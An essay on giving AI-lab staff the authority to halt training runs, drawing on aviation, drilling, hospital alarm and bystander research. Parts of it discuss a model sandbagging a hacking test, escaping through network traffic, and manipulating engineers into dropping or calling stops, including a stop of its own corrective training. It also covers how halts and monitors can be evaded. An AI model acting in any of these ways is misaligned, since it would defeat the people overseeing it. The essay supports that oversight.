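Anaesthetists have adapted the two-challenge rule for the operating room. A doctor who raises a concern and gets no adequate answer raises it again. If that fails, the doctor goes to someone more senior or takes other action to protect the patient. Researchers have tested whether teaching the rule makes doctors more likely to speak up, using simulated operations in which an actor playing a colleague does something questionable.

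In *Teaching Residents the Two-Challenge Rule* (Pian-Smith, Simon and colleagues, 2009), trainee anaesthetists took part in simulated cases before and after a session on the rule. They also learned to say what they had seen and why it worried them, then ask for the other person's view. Afterwards they challenged senior doctors more often and more effectively. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, or from guessing what the second case was about, because the same trainees did both sets.

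In *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (2016), Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues describe a more rigorous test with practising anaesthetists. Before the simulation, they randomly assigned some of the doctors to a short workshop on speaking up. These doctors did not speak up significantly more than the others.

The two results may differ because trainees are still forming their habits, or because the workshop was too short to change experienced doctors' habits. The randomised design makes the second result more convincing, so an AI developer should not expect much from a single afternoon's course. A developer could run a similar test on its own engineers. A colleague playing the lead would insist on continuing a simulated run after the logs showed an escape, and the developer would count how many engineers paused it.

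## Why people who may stop the work often do not

Airline pilots go on to land in about 97% of the cases where their company's rules tell them to abandon the approach, a manoeuvre called a go-around. Either pilot may usually call for one, so crews have about as clear a right to stop as any workforce. In *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a study commissioned by the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, Blajev and Curtis (2017) investigated why crews use this right so rarely.

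### Landings that the rules say to abandon

On a stable approach, the aircraft is lined up with the runway at the right speed and rate of descent, with suitable engine power and its wheels and flaps set for landing. The crew has also finished the checklists. The Foundation recommends meeting all these conditions by 1,000 feet above the ground in cloud, or 500 feet in clear weather. Most airlines require a go-around if any item is outside its limits below the set height. The crew can still go around until they deploy the thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft after touchdown.

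Between 3.5% and 4% of landing approaches are unstable, and crews abandon about 3% of those, or roughly one in every 1,000 approaches overall. Airlines that track their own figures gave Blajev and Curtis similar numbers in private, except for a couple that claimed their crews abandon nearly 100% of unstable approaches.

The rule has a good reason behind it. IATA, the airlines' trade association, reports in *Examining Unstable Approaches Risk Mitigating Efforts* that an unstable approach contributed to 26% of approach and landing accidents between 2016 and 2020. If about 4% of approaches in those years were unstable, an unstable approach was roughly eight times as likely as a stable one to end in an accident.

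But the risk is so small that it remains tiny even when multiplied by eight. Airliners had nine fatal approach and landing accidents in 2024 (Werfelman, 2025), among tens of millions of flights. A pilot who lands when the rule requires going around nearly always lands safely, and may conclude that the rule is too strict. Going around also has its own dangers. Crews report that one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding an aircraft limit.

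### What the pilots remembered

The researchers asked 2,340 pilots about the last time they had gone around or landed from an unstable approach. If a pilot had done both in the past five years, the researchers chose at random which one to ask about. This kept them from simply comparing cautious pilots with bold ones.

Pilots who described a go-around and pilots who described a landing differed most, in their recollections of the approach itself, on how dangerous it had seemed. On a scale from 1 to 6, the go-around group rated the risk at 4.20 on average and the landing group at 2.36. The two groups were equally confident that they could fly a go-around, and almost equally willing in general to challenge a colleague (4.92 and 4.96).

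Few of them had reason to fear their employer. Across the whole survey, only 3% to 7% of pilots said their company reprimanded people for going around, while 43% to 50% said it reprimanded them for landing from an unstable approach. They also rated company pressure to land as a very weak influence on their decision. Colleagues had more effect. When pilots went around, 56% recalled somebody prompting them to, compared with 13% when they landed. More than half of those who landed had not discussed a go-around at all.

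Many pilots regretted landing but also considered their company's criteria unrealistic. They thought they should be on the right flight path by about 800 feet, but could safely correct their speed and rate of descent down to 500 feet.

The pilots were recalling flights from about three years earlier, and an approach that ended safely may seem less risky in retrospect. The survey randomized only which flight each pilot described, so it cannot prove that a low sense of danger caused the landing. Even so, the survey makes it unlikely that pilots landed mainly because they feared punishment.

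### Stop-work authority offshore

Federal regulations (published online in the eCFR) require operators of US offshore oil and gas facilities to give everyone the right and duty to stop work or decline a task when there is an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. The danger must be one that could reasonably lead to death, serious injury or significant environmental harm.

Anyone who receives a notice to stop must comply immediately, while the person in charge of the job makes sure it stops safely. Work may resume only when the person with ultimate authority over the facility determines there is no danger, and that decision must be in writing. New staff learn the procedure during orientation, and crews review it at every safety meeting.

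This rule is more complete than any that OpenAI or Anthropic has published for its staff. But it applies only if an imminent danger exists, and a worker's honest belief in one is not enough, so a worker who is unsure may hesitate. It would also suit AI development poorly, because a worrying test result may point to harm that is months away.

The offshore regulator issued the stop-work rule in 2013, partly to combat complacency, according to Reuters Events' *Personnel to get stop-work authority under strengthened SEMS II*. Three years earlier, the Deepwater Horizon rig had exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. BP, which was drilling the well, and Transocean, which owned the rig, already had stop-work policies.

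Hours before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the crew tested whether the well was properly sealed. They released the pressure in the drill pipe, but it kept building up again, a sign that oil and gas were getting into the well. A second pipe showed no pressure, and someone explained the first reading as a harmless "bladder effect". The crew accepted this, passed the test and began pumping in seawater to replace the heavy mud that was holding back the oil and gas. Experts consulted by the national commission that investigated the disaster dismissed the bladder effect as a fiction, according to its report *Deep Water* (2011).

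Federal investigators listed the crew's failure to stop work after several warnings among the contributing causes of the Deepwater Horizon blowout. Fear may have played a part. In a survey on the rig about a month earlier, cited in *Deep Water*, 46% of crew members thought that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. But the crew's response to the pressure test looks more like a misjudgement of the danger. Anyone who believed that the "bladder effect" explained the abnormal pressure had no reason to stop, even without any fear of reprisals.

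Disasters are a poor guide to how often workers use this authority on an ordinary day. In a survey of more than 2,600 employees that Ragain and colleagues reported in *Drilling Contractor* in 2011, respondents said they intervened in only about two of every five unsafe acts they saw. The figure is self-reported, and the consultancy behind the survey sells intervention training.

The findings in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) are more encouraging. Workers often decided to stop, but they were usually deciding how to do the job, not trying to prevent an accident. Procedures rarely led them to stop. An electrician who puts down the tools to find a better ladder has stopped work, but would probably not call it using stop-work authority.

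Workers may stop much more readily when stopping is a normal part of doing the job well than when it means abandoning what they set out to do, as it does for a pilot who breaks off a landing. Briefly pausing a training run could become a normal part of the job if engineers regularly did it for minor reasons.

### Twenty minutes at Davis station

The escalator accident in Somerville is a simpler case because the riders had no boss to fear and risked nothing by pressing the stop button. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station. His clothing caught in the machinery and tightened around his throat.

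Over the next 22 minutes, more than a dozen people passed him, according to Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026). Perez notes that they were using the staircase alongside. Two pulled at him briefly and moved on. Nobody pressed the marked stop button until an employee arrived at 5:21. The inspector on duty had been working through the station's list of opening tasks.

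Accounts differ on when anyone called for help. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* says a passer-by called the emergency number after about 18 minutes, while Infobae reports that nobody had contacted the emergency services by the time the employee stopped the escalator.

The Nightly's *Escalator accident* reports that the transit authority responded by reminding the public that anyone may press the red button in an emergency. The reminder helps riders who did not know this, but the video cannot show how many did not. Others may have thought McCluskey was drunk or asleep, or assumed that help was on its way.

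In another accident at the same station that year, the rider just ahead of the victim did press the button, and the victim escaped with a hand injury (WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026)). That rider was there when the accident happened, whereas the people who passed McCluskey came upon a man already on the ground, and some of them could see others walking by.

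### Not recognising the hazard

People often judge whether something is an emergency by watching others. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Latané and Darley describe an experiment in which smoke entered a room where people were filling in a questionnaire. Of the people who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. Many of those who did not report it decided that it was steam or something else harmless.

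Suppose a researcher at an AI developer notices, nine days before a launch, that the model does worse on a hacking test than an earlier checkpoint did. The test may be faulty, or the model may be hiding what it can do. Meanwhile, the security team has seen odd network traffic, but the researcher cannot see the team's logs. Neither finding looks alarming on its own. Similarly, OpenAI's staff had some of the evidence in May but did not understand it until July.

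When a researcher finds a worrying result, seeing colleagues carry on preparing for the launch can make it seem harmless. The colleagues may be calm only because nobody has told them about the result, or because the researcher looks calm too.

The common belief that you need solid data or a solution before you raise a problem makes this worse. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) used interviews and surveys to identify this belief as one of several unspoken rules that keep employees quiet. The researcher cannot get solid data without access to the logs, and an initial halt is meant for this kind of uncertainty.

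### Assuming that someone else will act

*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) describes an experiment in which students talking over an intercom heard one of the group apparently having a seizure. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed that four others could hear it too.

More bystanders do not necessarily make a rescue less likely. If five people each had a 31% chance of acting, and each decided independently, at least one would act about 84% of the time, almost exactly as often as a lone bystander would. Philpot and colleagues, cited by Perez, studied surveillance footage of public conflicts and found that at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten.

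However, a fight is probably easier to recognise than a reason to stop AI work, and people who see nobody else reacting do not decide independently. Giving five people the power to stop work may therefore be no safer than giving it to one person who knows that they are responsible for using it.

IRMI's *Stop Work Authority and the Bystander Effect* and Safety+Health both warn that workers with stop-work authority may stay quiet because each expects someone else to speak. Giving everyone the authority can make this more likely, since no particular person has failed if nobody uses it.

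At an AI developer, a strange test result might appear on a page that forty people can open. A researcher who sees it assumes that the head of evaluations has seen it too, and the head of evaluations assumes that whoever ran the test would have reported a problem. Access to more information would help the researcher recognise the hazard, but it can also lead more people to assume that somebody else is dealing with it.

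### Expecting a penalty

Some workers have good reason to expect punishment. The United Steelworkers union (2022) warns that management may try to retaliate against those who stop work, and wants companies to negotiate stop-work authority with workers so that it protects them. But people also keep quiet to avoid penalties that no manager has threatened. *Stopping Unsafe Work Last Line of Defense* (Maurer, 2015) lists intimidation, pressure from colleagues and being new among workers' reasons for not stopping a job.

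In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, 85% of whom had at some point felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. They most often feared that others would see them as complainers or troublemakers. Somewhat fewer feared losing a job or promotion. A quarter thought that speaking up would make no difference.

Detert and Edmondson found that people may hold unspoken beliefs about the risks of speaking up without having had a bad experience with their current boss. These include the beliefs that they should not embarrass the boss in public or go over the boss's head, and that speaking up hurts a career. Halting a colleague's run could seem to do all three, so a team may stay silent even under a friendly manager, who may not know why.

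*Organizational Silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) puts more of the blame on management. It argues that managers who dislike criticism, or assume they know best, create organisations in which employees learn from one another that speaking up is pointless or dangerous. The paper does not test this theory, but the theory would explain why assertiveness training has limited effects when nothing else changes.

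Equity can make the penalty much larger. If the researcher has $2 million in shares and would forfeit half of them by leaving this year, dismissal would cost $1 million on top of the salary. Even a small chance of that loss may outweigh a vague suspicion about a test. The researcher might also worry about references, since only a few companies do this kind of work.

### Thinking the stop too costly

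A person may see the danger, feel responsible and trust the company not to retaliate, yet still decide that stopping would be too disruptive. The title of a paper by Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018), *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, describes this problem. They studied what helps and hinders workers in stopping for safety, and found that stopping depends on the circumstances of the work as well as the individual's willingness.

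The pressure to continue grows when the work is nearly finished. The aviation term is "press-on-itis", which means continuing an approach when conditions suggest abandoning it. An earlier Flight Safety Foundation analysis found it in 42% of 76 approach and landing accidents and serious incidents. The researcher faces similar pressure close to a launch. Customers have made plans, colleagues have worked weekends, and the researcher may think the test will probably turn out to be faulty anyway.

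The researcher's shares give little reason to avoid a short halt. In this example, an hour's halt that wastes $200,000 costs the researcher about 80 cents. If the halt delays the launch and the company loses 1% of its value, the researcher loses $20,000. A sensible owner of these shares would pause a run for an hour on quite weak evidence, but might think hard before risking the launch date. The researcher's decision therefore depends largely on how long the halt is likely to last.

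### Which remedy helps with which cause

A written right to stop is enough for someone who sees the danger, feels responsible and is only waiting for permission. It also helps those who think complaining is futile, because they no longer have to persuade anyone before work stops. It does much less to address the four causes above.

| Why nobody stops | What a written right changes | What might help |
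|---|---|---|
| Nobody recognises the hazard | Nothing | Limits fixed in advance, automatic alerts, and a way to compare findings between teams |
| Everybody expects someone else to act | Nothing, and it may spread responsibility more thinly | One named person on each shift who has to respond |
| The person expects a penalty | A little, if staff have seen the company keep its word | Protection for jobs and shares, and managers who thank people for stopping |
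| The stop seems too costly | Very little | Frequent checkpoints, a quick review, and spare time before the launch |

The wrong remedy can waste a lot of effort. Protecting the researcher's shares is worthwhile, but it will not reveal what is in the security team's logs. Sending an alert to forty people may leave all of them waiting for someone else to act.

Blajev and Curtis thought that automatic alerts for unstable approaches could be the most effective way to improve pilots' decisions. An alert gives both pilots the same fact, so a junior first officer doesn't have to defend a personal opinion against the captain's. Blajev and Curtis also favoured calls that a pilot must make on every approach. If pilots speak only when something is wrong, silence may mean that all is well, that nobody noticed a problem or that somebody was afraid to mention one. An AI developer could similarly have the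 engineer on duty report every hour whether there has been any unexplained network traffic.

Managers need to know how often people fail to stop, but most airline managers do not. In a separate survey of 128 managers, only about a quarter were willing to estimate how often crews across the industry obey the go-around rule. Those who did guessed 20% on average, about seven times the true figure. Over a third of managers disagreed that they debriefed every crew that broke the rule. Fewer than one in five of those who opened the survey completed it, and the researchers suspected that those who did were more concerned about the problem than most managers.

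Flight recorders give airlines the data to count these missed stops, and Blajev and Curtis recommend setting a target for compliance and following up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. AI developers could similarly search the past year's logs for every time a supposedly closed environment sent traffic outside, then check how often someone halted the run and ask those who didn't what they had seen and thought. If staff had halted only one run in thirty, their rate would be about the same as the airlines', even if every employee had the right to stop the run.

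## False stops, alarm fatigue and deliberate misuse

Anything that makes staff more willing to stop work also produces more false stops, which are stops made in good faith when there is no hazard. Suppose an AI developer lets 1,000 people halt its main training run, and each has a 0.1% chance of making a false stop in any given month. Each person would make one about every 83 years on average, but the chance that at least one person makes one in a given month is 63%.

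### How many stops would be false

Call the number of staff N and each person's monthly chance of a false stop p. One particular employee gets through the month without a false stop with probability 1 − p, here 99.9%. If people make their mistakes independently, all N of them get through it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one false stop is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

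The average number of false stops is N × p, which is one a month, or 12 a year. Workers at NUMMI pulled the cord 12 times about every two hours.

Now suppose that one real hazard arises each year and staff halt the run for it 80% of the time. That gives 0.8 warranted stops a year against 12 false ones, so only one stop in 16, about 6%, is warranted. The share can be this low even when staff have good judgement, because real hazards are rare in this example and a thousand people each have the chance to call a false stop.

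The company could raise the share of stops that are warranted by giving fewer people the power to stop a run. If only the 50 people closest to the run had it, they would make 0.6 false stops a year, and more than half of all stops would be warranted, provided they still caught 80% of the hazards. They might well catch fewer, because the person who notices a hazard could be outside that group, on the security team for example.

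### What a reviewer adds

A company can also let all 1,000 people keep the authority to stop work and have someone review each stop within the hour. Suppose the reviewer extends 80% of warranted stops and 10% of false ones.

| | False stops a year | Warranted stops a year | Share warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff make an initial halt | 12 | 0.8 | 6% |
| The reviewer extends the halt | 1.2 | 0.64 | 35% |
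| The reviewer lets the run resume | 10.8 | 0.16 | 1.5% |

Review makes an extended halt far more credible, since about one in three is now for a real hazard. But the reviewer also dismisses some real hazards that staff had caught, which cuts the number leading to an extended halt from 0.8 to 0.64 a year. Over 25 years, the reviewer would dismiss four of the 20 real hazards for which staff halted the run.

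### What an hour costs, and what two weeks cost

All these figures are assumptions, including the cost of a halt. At the $200,000 an hour assumed earlier for 100,000 chips, a two-week halt would cost about $67 million. This counts only idle chips, not the revenue lost if the halt delays a release.

A halt is worthwhile if it costs less than the loss it might avert multiplied by the chance of averting it. For a loss of $1 billion, a one-hour halt is worthwhile if the chance of averting the loss is more than 0.02%, or one in 5,000. For a two-week halt, the chance must be more than 6.7%, or about one in 15.

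If a halt always averts the loss when the hazard is real, one employee's unreviewed stop has a 6% chance of averting it. That is about 300 times the chance needed to justify a one-hour halt, but slightly less than the chance needed to justify a two-week halt. Once a reviewer has agreed, the chance is 35%, which is enough to justify two weeks.

On the same figures, one person's word would justify a halt of about 13 days, so the case for a one-hour stop is much stronger than the case against a two-week one. The better argument for reviewing a stop early is that a review costs little and prevents a lot of waste. If every stop automatically lasted two weeks, the run would be halted for about half the year. By ending most false stops after an hour, the reviewer saves over $700 million a year in idle chips. The hazards that the reviewer wrongly dismisses cost $160 million a year on average.

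The reviewer's rejection of a stop should not always be final, though. A rejected stop still has a 1.5% chance of being for a real hazard, and with $1 billion at stake, that would justify pausing for about three days. If the engineer still disagrees after the first review, a second opinion that takes a few hours is worth the delay.

### Different losses and shared mistakes

The conclusion about two weeks depends heavily on how much damage the halt might prevent.

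| Loss the halt could avert | Chance needed for an hour | Chance needed for two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2% | None is enough, since the halt costs more than the loss |
| $100 million | 0.2% | 67% |
| $1 billion | 0.02% | 6.7% |
| $10 billion | 0.002% | 0.67% |

A two-week halt is not justified for a potential loss of $100 million, even if the reviewer supports the stop, but for a loss of $10 billion it is justified on one person's word, without review or even after the reviewer has rejected the stop. A one-hour halt on one person's word is worthwhile for any loss above about $3.2 million, which is less than the lowest estimate of what OpenAI spent on computing to investigate the Hugging Face attack. A company can therefore allow the initial halt without first agreeing on how dangerous its models are, but it has to address that question when it decides on an extended halt.

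The calculation also assumes that people make mistakes independently, which is often untrue. A confusing log may mislead everybody who reads it. Suppose that staff make their mistakes in groups of ten, all misreading the same log in the same way. The 12 mistaken judgements a year would then cause only 1.2 stops, and the share of stops that are warranted would rise from 6% to 40%, enough to justify two weeks without a review. But ten people who agree would then be hardly more convincing than one, because they would all be relying on the same log.

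Review catches fewer false stops when the reviewer shares the staff's mistakes. If the reviewer comes from the same team and trusts the same misleading log, half of the false stops might pass review instead of a tenth. Only about 10% of extended halts would then be warranted, which is barely enough to justify a two-week halt. The reviewer should preferably check a different source of evidence, such as the network equipment's records.

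### The unilateralist's curse

The false-stop formula also appears in a philosophical argument against letting individuals act alone. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Any one of them can take a step that affects the others, and each judges independently whether it would do more good than harm. A harmful step still happens if just one member overestimates its value enough. This becomes more likely as the group grows, even though nobody is selfish or biased.

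In their model, each person's estimate is the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, the step is a bad idea, but one person acting alone would still take it about 16% of the time. With four people who can each act, the chance that at least one takes it is about 50%.

When 1,000 employees can each halt a run, the halt is the unilateral act. Bostrom and colleagues include such cases in the unilateralist's curse and call them spoiling, because any one member can prevent something that needs everybody's cooperation, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. The mathematics is the same as when any one member can act for the whole group, but with the sign reversed, so the most pessimistic employee decides and the company stops too often.

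Among competing AI developers, the unilateral act is to go ahead. If four companies hold back a dangerous kind of model and a fifth thinks it is safe, the fifth releases it. The same can happen inside a company if any team may connect a model to the internet without asking the others. The unilateralist's curse then makes dangerous actions too likely, and a colleague's power to stop them is a partial remedy.

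The unilateralist's curse is also milder when people can undo the act, as they can with a pause. But Bostrom and colleagues warn that even reversible acts waste resources, and that people who disagree may waste more by repeatedly undoing each other's acts. For example, an engineer could halt a run, the lead could restart it, and a second engineer could halt it again.

#### Should the engineer hesitate?

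One remedy is for each person to demand stronger evidence before acting alone. They consider what it would mean if they were the only one in the group who wanted to act. If nineteen colleagues have looked at the same log and think the run is safe, they may know something that the twentieth person does not.

This is sensible advice when the colleagues have actually looked. The night-shift engineer's colleagues are asleep, so the engineer can't infer anything about the log from their silence. Airline pilots also land from 97% of unstable approaches, which suggests that people with a right to stop often use it too little. Bostrom and colleagues accept that more conformity would do harm in a group whose members are already too reluctant to act alone. A developer's staff are probably more likely to halt too rarely than too often, so telling them to think twice before an initial halt would address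 the wrong problem.

Bostrom and colleagues raise another objection themselves, this one from history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought that he should not. If he had deferred to the majority, the public would not have learned what the papers contained. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the unilateral acts that went well better than those that went badly, and that a vote including outsiders might have supported Ellsberg. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises their admission that history does not clearly favour conformity. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* adds that the curse does not affect everyone who can act alone, since those who allow for their own fallibility already act more cautiously.

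Another remedy lets people keep their own opinions but gives one person the decision. Bostrom and colleagues show that even letting the tallest member decide would remove the group's bias, though they do not recommend it. A reviewer on duty could play the same part after an initial halt. The engineer who halted the run could still think the reviewer was wrong, but would not halt it again on the same evidence.

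### One approval or two

An initial halt followed by a review combines two ways of organising decisions that the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985) compared in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*. In what they call a polyarchy, either of two decision-makers can approve a project alone. In a hierarchy, both must approve it.

Suppose each of them approves 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. The polyarchy then approves 96% of the good projects, because a project is rejected only if both reject it, but also 36% of the bad ones. The hierarchy approves only 4% of the bad projects, but just 64% of the good ones. Which arrangement is better depends on how many projects are good, and on whether it is worse to approve a bad one or to reject a good one.

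If stopping the run is the "project", the initial halt works like a polyarchy, since any employee can approve it. The extended halt works like a hierarchy, since the employee and the reviewer must both approve it. That is why the share of real hazards leading to a long halt fell to 64% (80% of 80%) in the earlier example.

Sah and Stiglitz show that a polyarchy in which any one member can veto a project gives the same results as a hierarchy in which everyone has to approve it. Stop-the-line authority is therefore a polyarchy for stopping a run and a hierarchy for continuing it. This makes it easy to stop and hard to continue, at least for the first hour.

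Their model also suggests that a review can make staff more willing to act. Under their assumptions, members of a polyarchy should be stricter than members of a hierarchy, because nobody will check what they approve. Similarly, an engineer would want strong evidence before calling a halt that would last two weeks, but could call one over a strange line in a log if a colleague will check it within the hour. The danger is that neither may think carefully about the halt, because the engineer expects the reviewer to do so and the reviewer assumes the engineer had a good reason.

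A company could also require two employees to agree before the initial halt. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) study how large a committee should be and how many members should have to agree, weighing the mistakes a committee avoids against the cost of more evaluation. A second person would prevent many false stops, particularly if that person consulted different evidence. But a second person may be hard to reach at night, so this rule would suit decisions to hold back a release better than decisions to halt an overnight training run.

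### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

The greatest harm from false stops may be that people no longer take the next stop seriously. Hospital staff call this alarm fatigue. After many alarms that needed no action, people respond less to later ones.

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every monitor alarm in five intensive-care units at a San Francisco hospital over 31 days. The 77 beds produced more than 2.5 million alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but the audible ones still came to 187 per bed per day. A patient brushing their teeth could trigger a false alarm, and when trained nurses checked 12,671 alarms that signalled six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm, they found that 88.8% were false.

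The nurses confirmed that 168 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, were true, but 93% of these episodes were too short to need treatment.

Drew and colleagues describe a death, reported in the press in 2010, in which a patient's monitor repeatedly signalled a low heart rate before the heart stopped. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing the alarms, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. Drew and colleagues did not measure how much the alarms in their study dulled the staff's response.

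On children's wards, only 0.5% to 1% of alarms call for any action, according to *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms*. A stop at the imaginary AI developer would be at least six times as likely to be justified. Stops would also be much rarer, since the developer's 1,000 employees would produce as many false stops in a year as one intensive-care bed produces audible alarms in an hour and a half.

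### Can hospitals safely have fewer alarms?

In *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) tested bed and chair alarms, which sound when a patient at risk of falling gets up. They randomly assigned 18 hospital wards in Melbourne either to use fewer alarms or to try to eliminate them. The wards made the change at different times, so the researchers could compare them with wards that had not changed yet. Hospital representatives had agreed beforehand to tolerate up to two more falls per 1,000 occupied bed days.

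Using fewer alarms narrowly passed this test, with the largest plausible increase in falls right at the limit. Eliminating alarms did not pass, because the increase could have been as large as 3.68 falls. The data were also compatible with fewer falls, so this does not prove that elimination is dangerous. Many wards also missed their targets. Wards told to eliminate alarms had none in use in only 29 of 45 monthly observations.

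Attempts to reduce unnecessary alarms from heart and breathing monitors have had mixed results. A review, *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, cites a study by Clemenson and Tellson in which adjusting the limits for heart and breathing rates by 15% cut unnecessary alarms by 43% without making patients less safe. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, false alarms fell from 79.5% to 48.9% of the total after nurses had training. But the number of true alarms nearly doubled over the same period, so the patients may have been different, which could account for part of the improvement. In a pilot project by Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016), *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, new default settings and some training were not enough to reduce alarm fatigue.

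These studies support removing the causes of unnecessary alarms, but they give less reason to expect staff to start paying attention again quickly. On children's wards, 9% to 25% of patients account for most alarms. If a few badly configured training environments cause most of an AI developer's false stops, fixing those environments would help more than telling everyone to be careful.

### How a person differs from a monitor

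A heart monitor sounds the same alarm for a failing heart and a loose wire, but an engineer who stops the line can explain what happened, how unusual it is and what else might have caused it. A reviewer can then ask questions and perhaps settle the matter in five minutes.

An engineer who makes a stop also faces consequences, even if only an awkward conversation in the morning. This discourages both frivolous and warranted stops. Unlike a monitor, which keeps sounding when everyone ignores it, an engineer whose first two stops annoyed the team may not make a third. If a company handles false stops badly, people may no longer raise concerns, and those who should listen may no longer pay attention.

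The night-shift engineer's stop also takes effect whether or not anyone else is paying attention. Fatigue would affect the review an hour later, when a reviewer who has cleared eleven false stops clears the twelfth without opening the log. If the reviewer extended only 40% of warranted stops instead of 80%, the number of real hazards leading to an extended halt would fall from 0.64 to 0.32 a year.

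With a dozen stops a year, alarm fatigue is probably a smaller danger than lack of practice. Automated monitoring, however, could give an AI developer as many alarms as a hospital has. If OpenAI's monitor paged its teams for harmless activity several times a night, they might get used to declaring alerts false within the 30 minutes they have. An engineer who has seen hundreds of harmless warnings in a network log may also scroll past the one that should have led to a stop.

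### Sabotage and personal leverage

Somebody might also halt a run for reasons unrelated to safety. A competitor or a foreign government could recruit an employee or steal an employee's password, then halt runs to slow the company down. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour should reduce this risk.

The limit works well against a single stop, which costs $200,000 on the earlier assumptions, but less well against repeated stops. An employee who halted the run for an hour every day would cost the company $73 million a year. The company would presumably notice the pattern by the second week, and could then require a second person to support any further stop by that employee unless there was new evidence.

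A saboteur with this much access can usually do worse things more quietly, such as corrupting the training data or deleting checkpoints. A halt is visible at once and can be traced to the person who called it. Stop-the-line authority therefore adds little to what a malicious insider can already do, unless halting a run also switches off the systems that monitor it. An attacker could then use a false stop to act unobserved, so monitoring should continue during a halt.

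An employee could also use the power for personal advantage. Someone who wants a promotion might hint at a safety concern the week before a launch, or a researcher might halt a rival team's run to free up its chips. An employee who expects to be fired could call a stop so that the dismissal looks like retaliation. Such motives are hard to prove, and investigating them will frighten honest staff too. It is safer to judge the evidence for the stop and make sure nobody gains from it, for example by leaving the halted run's chips idle for the first hour instead of giving them to another team.

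NUMMI's good record is only partly reassuring. A car worker who pulled the cord out of spite gained very little, but a one-day delay to a frontier model's launch could be worth a lot to a competitor or to someone betting on the developer's shares.

### Manipulation by the model

A model that can persuade people might talk an engineer out of a warranted stop, for example by giving a convincing innocent explanation for suspicious network requests. It could also talk someone into a false one, such as stopping a training run meant to correct the model's own behaviour.

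Giving more people the power to call a stop makes it harder for a model to prevent one, because it would have to mislead everyone who had seen the evidence. It also makes a false stop easier to cause, because the model would only have to mislead the most gullible of 1,000 people. A prevented stop is the more serious danger, since a model that has escaped can do lasting damage, while a false stop ends after a review. This favours letting many people call the initial halt.

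Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that one designated person carry out pause instructions from technical staff, with more senior staff taking turns in the role. While on duty, this person would have no contact with the model, so that it could not manipulate them. This isolation would suit a reviewer even better, since the reviewer also decides whether the run may resume. An engineer who has been talking to the model could still repeat its arguments to the reviewer, so the reviewer should look at records that the model could not have written or altered. The initial halt should not depend on reaching one person, who might be asleep or on the phone.

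### Staff who object to the whole pace of development

An employee may call a stop because they think nobody should be training such models at all. This is the hardest case, since the employee is neither lying nor seeking any advantage, and may even be right.

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing publicly that his employer and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". According to The Irish Times, he said that incidents like the Hugging Face attack had made him more afraid that models were advancing faster than companies could control them. One colleague wrote in a group chat that Coxon was only repeating in public what they had all been saying. In the following days, staff at several developers urged their executives to pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill everyone within the next decade at more than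 10%.

Someone with beliefs like these could justify halting almost any run using the earlier calculation. Suppose they value the loss at $10 trillion, which is very low for the death of everyone. A chance of less than one in 100,000 of preventing that loss would then justify a two-week halt. The chance must be that this particular halt averts the loss, and pausing one run while every other developer carries on may do almost nothing about the general danger. But nobody can show that the chance is below one in 100,000, so the argument would never end.

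The limit of one hour would not help much either. If 24 people each halted a run for a different hour of the day, the run would make no progress. "Pacing the Frontier", the employees' open letter of July 2026, shows that a developer may have many more than 24 employees with serious worries. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a count of 546 signatories at Anthropic, almost 10% of its staff, and 350 at OpenAI, about 3%. If Anthropic's signatories took turns, each would need to stop a run only once every 23 days to keep it halted permanently.

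As thezvi emphasises, the letter asked for preparation for a slowdown, not for a slowdown now, so people could sign it even if they disagreed about whether the time had come. This distinction was easy to lose, and Euronews left it out of its headline, *The people building AI are asking governments to 'decelerate' the industry* (2026).

A signature on the letter is therefore poor evidence that someone would abuse the power to stop work, so a company should not take that power away from everyone who signed. It should instead judge each stop by whether the employee can name a specific hazard in the work they are halting.

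Coxon's general fear would not meet this condition, but the incident that strengthened it would have. The fear that "Models are advancing faster than we can control them" applies equally to every run, and a reviewer could not check it within the hour or tell when it would be safe to resume. If someone instead reported that "This run is sending requests to an address that none of us recognises", the reviewer would know where to look and what would settle the question.

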